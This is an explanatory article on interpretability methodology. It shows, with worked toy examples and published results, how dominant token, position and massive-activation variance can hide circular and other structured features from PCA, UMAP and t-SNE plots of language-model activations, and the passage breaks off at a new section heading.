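# Why principal component analysis can miss structured features in language model activations when token identity dominates the variance

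## Activations, principal components and the search for shapes

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with too many dimensions to plot. It finds the directions along which the data vary most, and a researcher can then plot the data along the top two or three. People who study the inner workings of language models use PCA to look for patterns in activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Some of these patterns have a recognisable shape. In several models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. But much of the variation can come from other things, such as which word appears at a given place in the text. A plot of the top directions may then not show a pattern that the model contains.

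### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token to an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) looked up in a table with one entry per vocabulary item. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

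Whatever the model works out from context comes afterwards, by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, as a stack of layers that share one running vector per token position. They call it the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After $L$ layers the vector at position $i$ is therefore

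$$x_i = e(t_i) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$. The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions, and in this way "river" can leave a mark on the vector for "bank" a few words later. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position by itself.

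Information in the stream, including the token's embedding, stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints that some components do this, but a vector deep in the model can still strongly reflect the token it began as. Models encode word order separately, and their methods differ. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model still widely used in research, adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Meta's LLaMA instead rotates vectors inside its attention layers and adds no position vector to the stream (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*).

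An activation is the vector that a model computes at one token position in one layer. It is usually taken from the residual stream, though researchers also record the vector a layer is about to add to the stream. Activations have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones; those in LLaMA-7B have 4,096. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Reading an activation number by number is therefore of little use, so researchers look for directions and shapes.

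### Features as directions and as manifolds

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, given by a unit vector $v$, and the activation extends further along $v$ when the property is more strongly present. An activation is then a sum of a few such vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

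Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, widened this definition. For them a feature is a function $f$ that assigns to each input in some set a point with $d_f$ coordinates, and an activation is the sum

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i f_i(t).$$

Each matrix $V_i$ maps the values of one feature into activation space, and different matrices map into nearly perpendicular subspaces. If a matrix has only one column, its feature lies along a single direction, as in the simple account.

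Their best-known example is the weekday circle in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues found it by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. In the part of the activations that one such group accounts for, the seven weekday tokens lie around a circle in calendar order. In an idealised version, day $k$ (with Monday as 0) sits at

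$$f = \left(r\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; r\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

One coordinate is not enough to identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. The circle also does not split into two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. On a circle, each cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, so the two coordinates are not independent. For the weekday points, they tried a range of rotations and estimated the mutual information between the coordinates. The minimum was about 0.95 bits, whereas independent coordinates would give zero.

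A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which the value of a feature varies. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) distinguish its intrinsic dimension, the number of quantities needed to specify a point on it, from its extrinsic dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and extrinsic dimension 2. Other curves have a higher extrinsic dimension. Gurnee and colleagues see this curvature as a compromise, because giving every value its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single straight line would not keep the values far enough apart.

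The shape matters when changing what a model does. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The car's position lay along a curve in the model's activations. Moving an activation along the curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills. A straight line between two points on the curve passed through activations that produced garbled images.

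### Principal component analysis, step by step

Suppose a researcher has collected $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer, each with $d$ coordinates. The standard procedure, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set it out, begins by centring the data: compute the mean $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every activation. The next step is the covariance matrix,

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top .$$

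This matrix contains the spread in every direction at once, because the variance of the data along any unit vector $a$ equals $a^\top S a$. Making that quantity as large as possible, with the length of $a$ held at 1, leads to the equation

$$S a = \lambda a .$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $S$, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, the eigenvectors are the principal components (PCs). The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. To draw the plot, the researcher uses $a_1^\top(x_i-\bar{x})$ and $a_2^\top(x_i-\bar{x})$ as the coordinates of each activation $x_i$.

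The share of the total spread that component $k$ accounts for is its explained variance,

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\operatorname{tr}(S)},$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances of all the original coordinates. Jolliffe and Cadima work through nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. There the first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7%, and a flat plot loses less than 5% of the variation. Activations are seldom so obliging. For scale, if the variance in LLaMA-7B were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each would explain about 0.02%, so a component with 5% is already a very wide direction, and yet a plot of two such components leaves out nine tenths of the spread.

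PCA uses no labels. Among all linear projections to the same number of dimensions, it finds the one with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their projections, which is a good reason to trust it as a summary. But this criterion depends on scale. If one source of variation grows tenfold in amplitude, its variance grows a hundredfold, and it moves up the ranking of components. When measurements have different units, statisticians first divide each by its standard deviation. This works poorly for activations, because their coordinates have no separate meaning and a dominant source of variation can be spread across many of them.

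Even in favourable conditions, the weekday circle did not come first in the PCA ranking. Engels and colleagues removed everything from the activations except the group of weekday directions, then ran PCA on what remained. The circle appeared in components 2 and 3. The two directions that span an evenly filled circle have equal variance, so they tend to rank next to each other. The first component held what they call intensity, the overall strength of the weekday signal, which makes the full shape more like a cone.

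The result of PCA also depends on how the activations are prepared. Ning and colleagues did not centre theirs, so that the origin would stay in place in their plots. The matrix they decomposed therefore contains an extra term, in effect $\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. When this mean is large, the first principal direction points roughly towards it. Others use labels at this stage and run PCA on one average activation per value of a variable, as in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026).

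### Neighbour plots: t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only project onto flat subspaces. The other popular plotting methods don't use a fixed projection. They place each point individually, keeping near neighbours together where possible.

The older method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formula for how strongly point $i$ counts point $j$ as a neighbour:

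$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_k-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

The algorithm tunes the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages the probabilities in the two directions for each pair, defines a similar set of probabilities for the points in the plot, and moves those points by gradient descent until the two sets match as closely as possible.

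UMAP builds an explicit graph. In the version that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced, each point gets links to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ is again a local scale. The two weights $a$ and $b$ that a pair may have, one from each end, merge into $a+b-ab$. The layout then works like a system of springs: linked points attract each other, randomly sampled others repel, and the forces weaken until the picture settles. A small $k$ brings out fine detail and tends to break the data into pieces. A large one favours the overall arrangement.

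Points that are close together in such a plot were probably close in the original space, although the fit is never perfect. Longer distances mean much less, because adding the same constant to every distance between different points in UMAP also raises $\rho_i$ by that constant and leaves all the weights unchanged. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE is likewise unaffected by adding a constant to every squared distance between different points. A dataset with clear clusters and one whose points are almost equally far apart can therefore produce exactly the same picture. In one demonstration, they took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different plots depending on the change. Points in high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant. t-SNE does show well-separated round clusters in the data as clusters, but it can also show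 clusters where the data have no well-separated groups. The sizes of clusters in the plot and the gaps between them are also unreliable.

This is a serious limitation of UMAP for someone looking for a circle. Seven groups of weekday tokens could appear as seven separate clusters whose arrangement carries little information. Ning and colleagues switched from UMAP to PCA when they studied the geometry of token positions, because UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes. McInnes and colleagues also warn that the axes of a UMAP plot have no specific meaning, and that with small, noisy samples the method can find structure in the noise.

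Large variation also dominates neighbour plots. The distance between two activations combines their differences in every direction, so the largest differences determine which points count as neighbours. Which differences are largest seems to vary by model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports on mixtures of local Gaussian clusters, with each mixture fitted to 100 million activations. The clusters grouped activations mainly by token type in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and more by meaning in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

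### Why researchers start with these plots

PCA and UMAP plots are quick to make. PCA needs no labels or trained probe, and its basic form has no settings to tune. UMAP has a few settings but is fast: McInnes and colleagues laid out 200,000 word vectors of 300 dimensions in about six minutes, while a standard t-SNE program took more than four and a half hours. The plots can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review that grew out of a seminar of specialists, defends them on this ground. It compares them to microscopes and telescopes, and reports that they have revealed mislabelled and duplicated samples. It also says that a pattern in a plot is a hypothesis that needs a separate test.

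A PCA plot with no visible structure is harder to interpret than one with a clear pattern. PCA orders directions by how much the collected activations vary along them, but a researcher usually wants to know whether the model represents a particular variable, and in what shape. The top components show that variable only when it is one of the main sources of variance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a case where it isn't. A model was fine-tuned on one dataset and then on a second, and its activations still encoded which material had come later. The two groups overlap completely on the first two principal components, which explain less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance. A linear probe, which is a linear function trained with labels to read a variable from activations, can still separate them along a direction the plot doesn't show.

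## How a strong token signal pushes a weaker structure out of view

A toy model of an activation is enough to work out when a direction drops out of the plot like this, and how far down the ranking it lands. Write the activation at one position as

$$x = \mu_t + s(\theta) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $t$ is the token at that position, and $\mu_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. The variable $\theta$ depends on the context, $s(\theta)$ is the point that represents its value, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that stands in for everything else. In real activations, the contextual part can differ between tokens, and much of the "noise" is other features that the researcher isn't studying. But the toy model can be solved exactly, and the results carry over fairly well.

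### Variance between tokens and within them

Group the $n$ activations by token, and let $m_t$ be the average of the $n_t$ activations that share token $t$. Each activation's deviation from the overall mean then has two parts:

$$x_i-\bar{x} = (m_{t_i}-\bar{x}) + (x_i-m_{t_i}).$$

In the covariance matrix, the cross terms between these two parts cancel, because the deviations from $m_t$ add up to zero within every token group. What remains (dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$, to keep the formula short) is

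$$S = \underbrace{\sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}(m_t-\bar{x})(m_t-\bar{x})^\top}_{B,\ \text{between tokens}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m_{t_i})(x_i-m_{t_i})^\top}_{W,\ \text{within tokens}} .$$

This identity holds for any data. Subtracting each token's mean from its activations removes $B$ and leaves $W$.

How the structure divides between $W$ and $B$ depends on how $\theta$ relates to the token. If $\theta$ varies independently of the token, $s(\theta)$ has the same average for every token, so the whole structure belongs to $W$. If the token fixes $\theta$, as the word "Tuesday" fixes the day, the structure belongs to $B$ and is part of the token signal. If the token only partly determines $\theta$, some of the structure belongs to each.

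The ratio $\operatorname{tr}(B)/\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the share of the variance that token identity explains. PCA ranks directions by their individual variances, so this share alone doesn't determine where a structure ranks. Suppose the token vectors and the structure lie in perpendicular subspaces and the noise is equal in all directions. A structured direction then ranks just below all the token directions with more variance. Two tokens differ along only one direction, so they can push a structure down by only one place however far apart they are, while fifty tokens can push it down by 49.

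### Fifty tokens and a circle

In a simple example, 50 equally common tokens have vectors that are all the same distance from each other, with a total variance of 100. They span 49 dimensions, each with a variance of $100/49 \approx 2.04$. The context determines an angle $\theta$, independent of the token, which the activation represents as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a separate plane. The points are spread evenly around the circle, so they have a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions. Noise adds a variance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 dimensions. The total variance is $100+1+10=111$, and the circle accounts for $1/111$ of it, or about 0.9%.

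With enough data, the principal components are as follows.

| Components | What varies | Variance of each | Share of total, each | Share of total, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | token identity | 2.05 | 1.85% | 90.5% |
| 50–51 | the circle | 0.51 | 0.46% | 0.9% |
| 52–1,000 | noise only | 0.01 | 0.009% | 8.5% |

A plot of the first two components shows 50 small spots, some of them overlapping. Colouring the points by angle doesn't reveal the circle, because every spot contains every colour. Collecting more data wouldn't reveal it either, because the circle contributes nothing to these two coordinates. A plot of components 50 and 51 shows a clean ring. The circle's signal has 50 times the variance of the noise in each of its directions, so it is weak only compared with the token signal.

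A researcher who lists the eigenvalues in order might notice two equal ones isolated between 2.05 and 0.01. Real spectra usually fall more smoothly, but they can be about as flat at the top. The first ten components hold 18.5% of the variance in this example and less than 30% in the activations from *Fresh in memory*.

Whether the circle comes first depends heavily on how the token variance is spread over directions. With 50 tokens, the circle takes up the first two components once the total token variance falls below 24.5, which is still more than 24 times the circle's variance. With 500 equally spaced tokens and the original total of 100, each token direction would have a variance of only 0.2, and the circle would again come first, even though token identity would still explain about 90% of the variance. Real token vectors are far from equally spaced, and a single unusual position can dominate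 the first component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this component holds 96.66% of the variance in GPT-2, but only 3.89% when the first position of each text is excluded.

### The same example in a neighbour plot

UMAP doesn't rank directions, but large differences still decide which points it links. In this example, the expected squared distance between two activations is

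$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 = 204\cdot[t_i\neq t_j] \;+\; 4\sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{2}\right) \;+\; 20 .$$

The bracket equals 1 when the tokens differ and 0 when they match. The last term comes from the noise, which is tiny in each dimension but adds up across 1,000 of them.

| Pair of activations | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| same token, same angle | 20 |
| same token, opposite angles | 24 |
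| different tokens, same angle | 224 |
| different tokens, opposite angles | 228 |

Two activations with the same token and opposite angles are far closer together than two with the same angle and different tokens. Suppose there are 50 tokens with 200 examples each, and UMAP links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours. All 15 will have the same token as the point, so the graph splits into 50 disconnected pieces, which the layout shows as 50 separate clusters.

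Within an island, noise changes these squared distances by about 0.9 in either direction, while the angle changes them by up to 4, so neighbours tend to have similar angles and the island may appear as a small ring. But no link connects an angle of 90° in one island to 90° in another, so each ring can have any orientation. The picture therefore does not show the shared circle, which is the structure of interest in this model.

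Raising UMAP's number of neighbours changes little until it exceeds the number of examples per token. UMAP then has to link examples of different tokens, but the noise in the squared distances between them has a standard deviation of about 4, as large as the entire effect of the angle. This noise is larger than it is between examples of the same token because the token vectors are far apart, so random displacements along the line between them change the squared distance more.

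t-SNE has the same weakness. Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, plotted vectors for thousands of Polish word forms. These were static word embeddings, one vector per word whatever the context, so the case is an analogy to language model activations and not an instance of them. Tense and person formed clear groups. Perfective and imperfective forms were scattered over the map with heavy overlap, yet a linear classifier told them apart with 97% accuracy, against 60% for always guessing the commoner class. Their explanation is that t-SNE cannot show a feature that accounts for little of the variance. The accuracy may be somewhat flattering. The 7,997 forms came from only 418 dictionary words, and the test left out one form at a time, so the classifier had usually seen close relatives of the form it was judging.

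### When components have nearly the same variance

In the 50-token example, the circle has its own pair of components because its variance differs from that of the other directions. If two directions have exactly equal variance, every rotation of the pair solves the eigenvalue equation equally well, and PCA returns one of them based on chance details of the sample.

For two directions with variances $a$ and $b$ and a sample covariance $c$ between them, the components turn away from the true directions by an angle $\varphi$, where

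$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2c}{a-b}.$$

Even when the true covariance between two directions is zero, their sample covariance $c$ is typically about $\sqrt{ab/n}$, where $a$ and $b$ are their variances and $n$ is the sample size. With 10,000 activations, a token direction with variance 2.05 and a circle direction with variance 0.51 mix by less than half a degree. If the token direction's variance were 0.50, the two would mix by 20 degrees or more.

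*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) proves a theorem for a fixed number of samples and a growing number of dimensions. When a group of eigenvalues is similar in size and large enough, the sample components converge to the subspace the group spans, but not to the individual directions in it. This is harmless if the group contains only the circle's two directions, because a rotated circle is still a circle. If the group also includes a token direction, each pair of components shows the circle from an angle, shifted by a different amount for each token.

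The two subspaces may also overlap from the start. A randomly oriented plane in 1,000 dimensions has on average about 5% of its variance inside any given 49-dimensional subspace. The leading components would then contain a trace of the circle, but it would be far too small to notice beside the differences between tokens.

### Structures that occupy many directions

A circle needs only two dimensions. Suppose the model represents the angle with ten circles at once, which make one to ten turns per cycle, and the total variance is still 1. Each of the 20 directions now has a variance of 0.05, which is five times the noise variance but a tenth of what each direction of the single circle had. With 100 directions, each would have 0.01, the same as the noise. Spreading the variance this way makes curves with a high extrinsic dimension, like those Gurnee and colleagues describe, harder for PCA to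 find, even though the typical distance between activations with different angles stays the same. Even someone who plotted the right components would see only a tangled two-dimensional projection of the curve.

Even a yes-or-no feature can be spread across many principal components. The difference between its two class averages is a single vector, so the feature occupies one direction, but that direction may not line up with any component. If it makes equal angles with 100 of them, each contains a tenth of the distance between the class averages, along with any other variation in that component.

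Something similar seems to happen in the Polish data. Orzechowska and Baayen gave their classifier the first few of 300 components, then gradually added more. The first ten were nearly enough to classify tense, but classifying words by the number of consonants at the start (two, three or four) took at least 200, even though the averages of three classes always lie in a plane. The first 100 components held 73% of the variance. Some of this information may come from spelling, because these embeddings are built from letter sequences, but vectors trained on whole words gave a similar pattern with lower accuracy.

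### When there are too few samples

So far the structure has had a component of its own somewhere in the ranking. With too few samples, it may have none.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain this with the spiked covariance model. The data have $p$ dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each, and one direction $u$ has extra variance $\beta$, the signal-to-noise ratio. Pure noise would ideally have all its eigenvalues equal to 1. In a finite sample they spread out, and when $p$ and $n$ are both large they fill the range from $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, where $\gamma=p/n$. An eigenvalue for the signal appears above this range only if

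$$\beta > \sqrt{p/n}.$$

In an example with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the noise eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91, and the detection threshold for the signal strength $\beta$ is about 0.71. At $\beta=1.5$, one eigenvalue lies outside the noise range, near 3.33. At $\beta=0.5$, the eigenvalue histogram looks the same as for pure noise.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an accurate direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the top sample component $\hat{u}$ and the true direction tends to

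$$\langle \hat{u},u\rangle^2 \to \frac{1-\gamma/\beta^2}{1+\gamma/\beta} \quad\text{for } \beta>\sqrt{\gamma},$$

and to zero otherwise, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out. At $\beta=1.5$ in the example above, this gives 0.58, so the component is still about 40 degrees off. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) reports an equivalent formula, due to the statistician Debashis Paul, for several signal directions at once, which is the situation with 50 tokens and a circle.

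PCA can easily detect the original circle. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 50, and the threshold with 10,000 activations is 0.32. The circle is missing from the usual plot only because directions with more variance rank above it. If its radius were 0.05 instead of 1, the ratio would be 0.125, and PCA would need more than 64,000 activations to detect it. Large collections of activations are easily that big, but small sets of hand-written prompts aren't. With 400 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, PCA can detect a direction only if its signal variance is more than three times the noise variance.

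These results are limits for large $p$ and $n$. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that at any fixed size there is no sharp cut-off, but a growing probability that the component no longer aligns with the signal.

*Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below the threshold, no unlabelled method can give a non-trivial estimate of a direction drawn uniformly at random. But if the researcher has labels giving the signal's value for each sample, multiplying every data vector by that value and averaging gives an estimate whose squared cosine with $u$ is about $\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$. For the case that looked like pure noise ($\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.5$), the squared cosine is about 0.5, compared with zero for PCA.

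Statisticians also use random-matrix theory to decide how many components to keep. Bandeira and colleagues warn that counting the eigenvalues above the noise range is often too simple, because real noise can differ between directions and may not be Gaussian. They describe an alternative that shuffles each coordinate's values independently across samples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps only the original components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data.

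In the 50-token example with 10,000 activations, this test would correctly keep 51 components, but it wouldn't show which two contain the circle. Shuffling also makes the token variance look like noise. If the token differences are spread about equally across all the coordinates, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about 0.19. A structure with a variance of 0.15 per direction would then fail the test, even though its variance is 15 times that of the real noise.

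### Why variance does not measure use

A direction with little variance can still strongly affect the model's behaviour. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can shrink a direction in its activations and enlarge the next layer's weights on it to compensate, leaving its behaviour unchanged.

In symbols, let $v$ be a unit vector and let $D = I+(c-1)vv^\top$, which multiplies the part of an activation along $v$ by $c$ and leaves the rest alone. If the next layer applies a matrix $M$, replace $M$ by $MD^{-1}$. Then

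$$(MD^{-1})(Dx) = Mx .$$

The output is identical, but the variance along $v$ has changed by a factor of $c^2$. Tripling the radius of the circle in the 50-token example would raise its variance to 4.5 in each direction and move it from components 50 and 51 to components 1 and 2. A network with reading weights a third as large would still compute the same output.

A network can solve the same task with very different hidden activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, where the readout can undo any invertible change to the hidden layer. They chose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden activations of those items formed the outline of an elephant. They also adjusted a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of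 two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training set.

Normalisation limits which changes to a transformer's residual stream are harmless. Before each attention or MLP layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream's vector. In many models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that rotations of the stream remain harmless, and *QuaRot* (2024) explains that this is because they don't change any vector's length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models using it can first be rewritten in RMSNorm form.

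Rotating the vectors leaves the PCA variances unchanged. Stretching them along a single direction changes these variances, but it also changes the vectors' lengths and so, in general, the output of the normalisation. Burns and colleagues' argument is therefore not exact for the residual stream.

Normalisation restrains the rescaling of dominant directions much more than that of the weak ones PCA is likely to miss. In the 50-token example, the average squared length of an activation is 111, taking the overall mean as zero. Shrinking the circle tenfold reduces this to about 110, which changes the length by less than half a percent. Shrinking the token vectors tenfold would cut the length to about a third of its original value.

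Nothing similarly restrains the value vectors inside an attention head, which carry the information the head copies from one position to another. A 2025 survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, lists the exact symmetries of attention, including any invertible change to a head's values paired with the inverse change to its output matrix. PCA on those vectors can therefore rank components very differently in two models that behave identically.

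Training also constrains the result, because it is more likely to produce some equivalent networks than others. Suppose one hidden direction has an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$, and the task fixes only their product $s$. Weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, amounts to a penalty on $a^2+b^2$, which is lowest when $a=b=\sqrt{s}$. Making $a$ ten times smaller and $b$ ten times larger raises the penalty about fiftyfold.

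Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions with the smallest total weight norm have hidden activations that are unique up to a rotation or reflection. In these solutions, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, hidden directions with more variance also have more effect on the output. The researchers also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights favours such constrained solutions, whereas requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or good generalisation does not.

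No comparable theorem covers a full language model, so it is unclear how closely a feature's variance tracks how much the model uses it in practice. The rescaling argument shows that a feature's variance can be out of proportion to its use, but not that training often makes it so. Weight decay gives some reason to expect the two to be loosely related. Even if they were closely related, a feature's low rank among the principal components would mean only that other things vary more in the chosen texts.

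### When PCA does find the structure

A strong token signal can help when token identity is itself the variable of interest. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), for example, each token stands for a combination of values of several factors, and different pairs of principal components of the token embeddings separate the values of different factors.

More often, researchers have to arrange the data so that competing sources of variance cancel. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction that separates true from false statements. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, subtracted from each activation the average for its answer, and took the difference within each pair. This removes most of the question's content, which both versions share. The sign of each difference along the first principal component then identified the correct answer 70.1% of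 the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Their own method, which searches for a direction that gives consistent answers, reached 71.2%, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Averaging has a similar effect. In the 50-token example, averaging 100 activations with the same angle but random tokens cuts the variance of each token direction from 2.04 to about 0.02. The circle's variance stays at 0.5, so its two directions become the first two principal components. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses this approach for a model playing repeated games, because a PCA of all individual activations would mix in differences between games, layers and conditions. After averaging, four components explained more than 60% of the variance.

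*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to 377 to 463 vectors per model, each representing one role the model played, such as a character or profession. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. On ordinary chat responses, components from the same analysis explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, and the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

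## What occupies the leading components of real language models

On ordinary text, a model's leading components can reflect a few activation vectors with extremely large norms, a token's position, its identity or spelling, or the word the model will predict next. The size of each effect varies across models and layers.

Uneven variance was a known problem before today's models. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2018) found that static word vectors share a large mean and vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that vectors in the later layers of early contextual models, including GPT-2, tend to point in similar directions. In many current models, much of the unevenness comes from very few activations.

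### A few enormous activations

At certain token positions, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than anywhere else. Researchers call these massive activations. Early MLP layers write them, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights must sum to 1 over the tokens available to it, so when none is relevant, a sink can absorb most of the weight.

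It takes very few such vectors to dominate a PCA. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the activations lies a distance $M$ from the others along one direction, and all other variation adds up to a variance of $s^2$. The variance along that direction is $p(1-p)M^2$, so its share of the total is

$$\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2+s^2}.$$

In GPT-2, about 1.4% of activations are unusually long. For the first component to account for 96.66% of the variance, they need to lie at a distance of about $46s$, where $s$ is the typical spread of the other activations.

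*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers ten models, mostly at the middle layer and on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. The first component accounts for anywhere from 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B). For several models, the researchers also refitted the PCA without the first position of each passage. Pythia, in the table below, is a family of open models built for research.

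| Model | Share of first component, all positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

Massive activations occur almost entirely at the first position in GPT-2 and Llama, but also at other positions in Pythia and Qwen. The number of long vectors fits this. First positions make up about 1.3% of the activations in these samples, and 1.4% of GPT-2's vectors are long. In Pythia-1.4B, 2.87% of the vectors are long, so removing the first positions leaves more than half of them. The formula then predicts a drop from 95.65% to about 92.5%, close to the measured 91.60%. In Pythia-160M, the same removal reduces the variance of the first component from 12.2 times that of everything else to 7.4 times, which suggests that other positions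 produce about 60% of the effect.

A test of the models' predictions supports this result. When the researchers replaced each activation's coordinate on the first component with a constant, the average prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they used the average for the same position instead, the loss returned almost exactly to its original value in both models, so the component held little beyond position that mattered for prediction. In Qwen, the constant raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, and the position average lowered it only to 4.44. In Pythia-1.4B, the position average also reversed only part of the increase.

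The figures depend heavily on how the researcher prepares the text. Llama normally receives a special marker at the start of each text. Without the marker, excluding the first position lowers the first component's share of the variance only to 91.25%, so massive activations must also appear at ordinary tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the first component holds 76.52% of the variance with the marker but only 8.79% without it.

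The first component's share of the variance also depends on text length. For Pythia-160M, it was 87.6% in chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% in chunks of 512 and 33.0% in contexts of 2,049. The ratio of the first component's variance to the remaining variance was 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49 respectively, so it fell to about a quarter of its previous value each time the length quadrupled. The formula predicts this pattern if each context contains a fixed number of massive activations. A researcher who samples long documents may therefore find that the first component accounts for a much smaller share of the variance than one who uses short prompts, even in the same model and layer.

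Massive activations are mainly a feature of the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, the shares change as follows, with all positions included.

| Where in Pythia-160M | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64.0% | 1.9% |
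| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% |

In untrained copies of the model, the first component stays near 4% or 5% of the variance at every layer, so its dominance comes from training. Ning and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the length of first-position vectors in GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B. They also fed LLaMA each token in its vocabulary in first position, and the great majority acquired very long vectors, so the effect there comes from the position and hardly depends on the token.

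### How one component changes what sparse autoencoders learn

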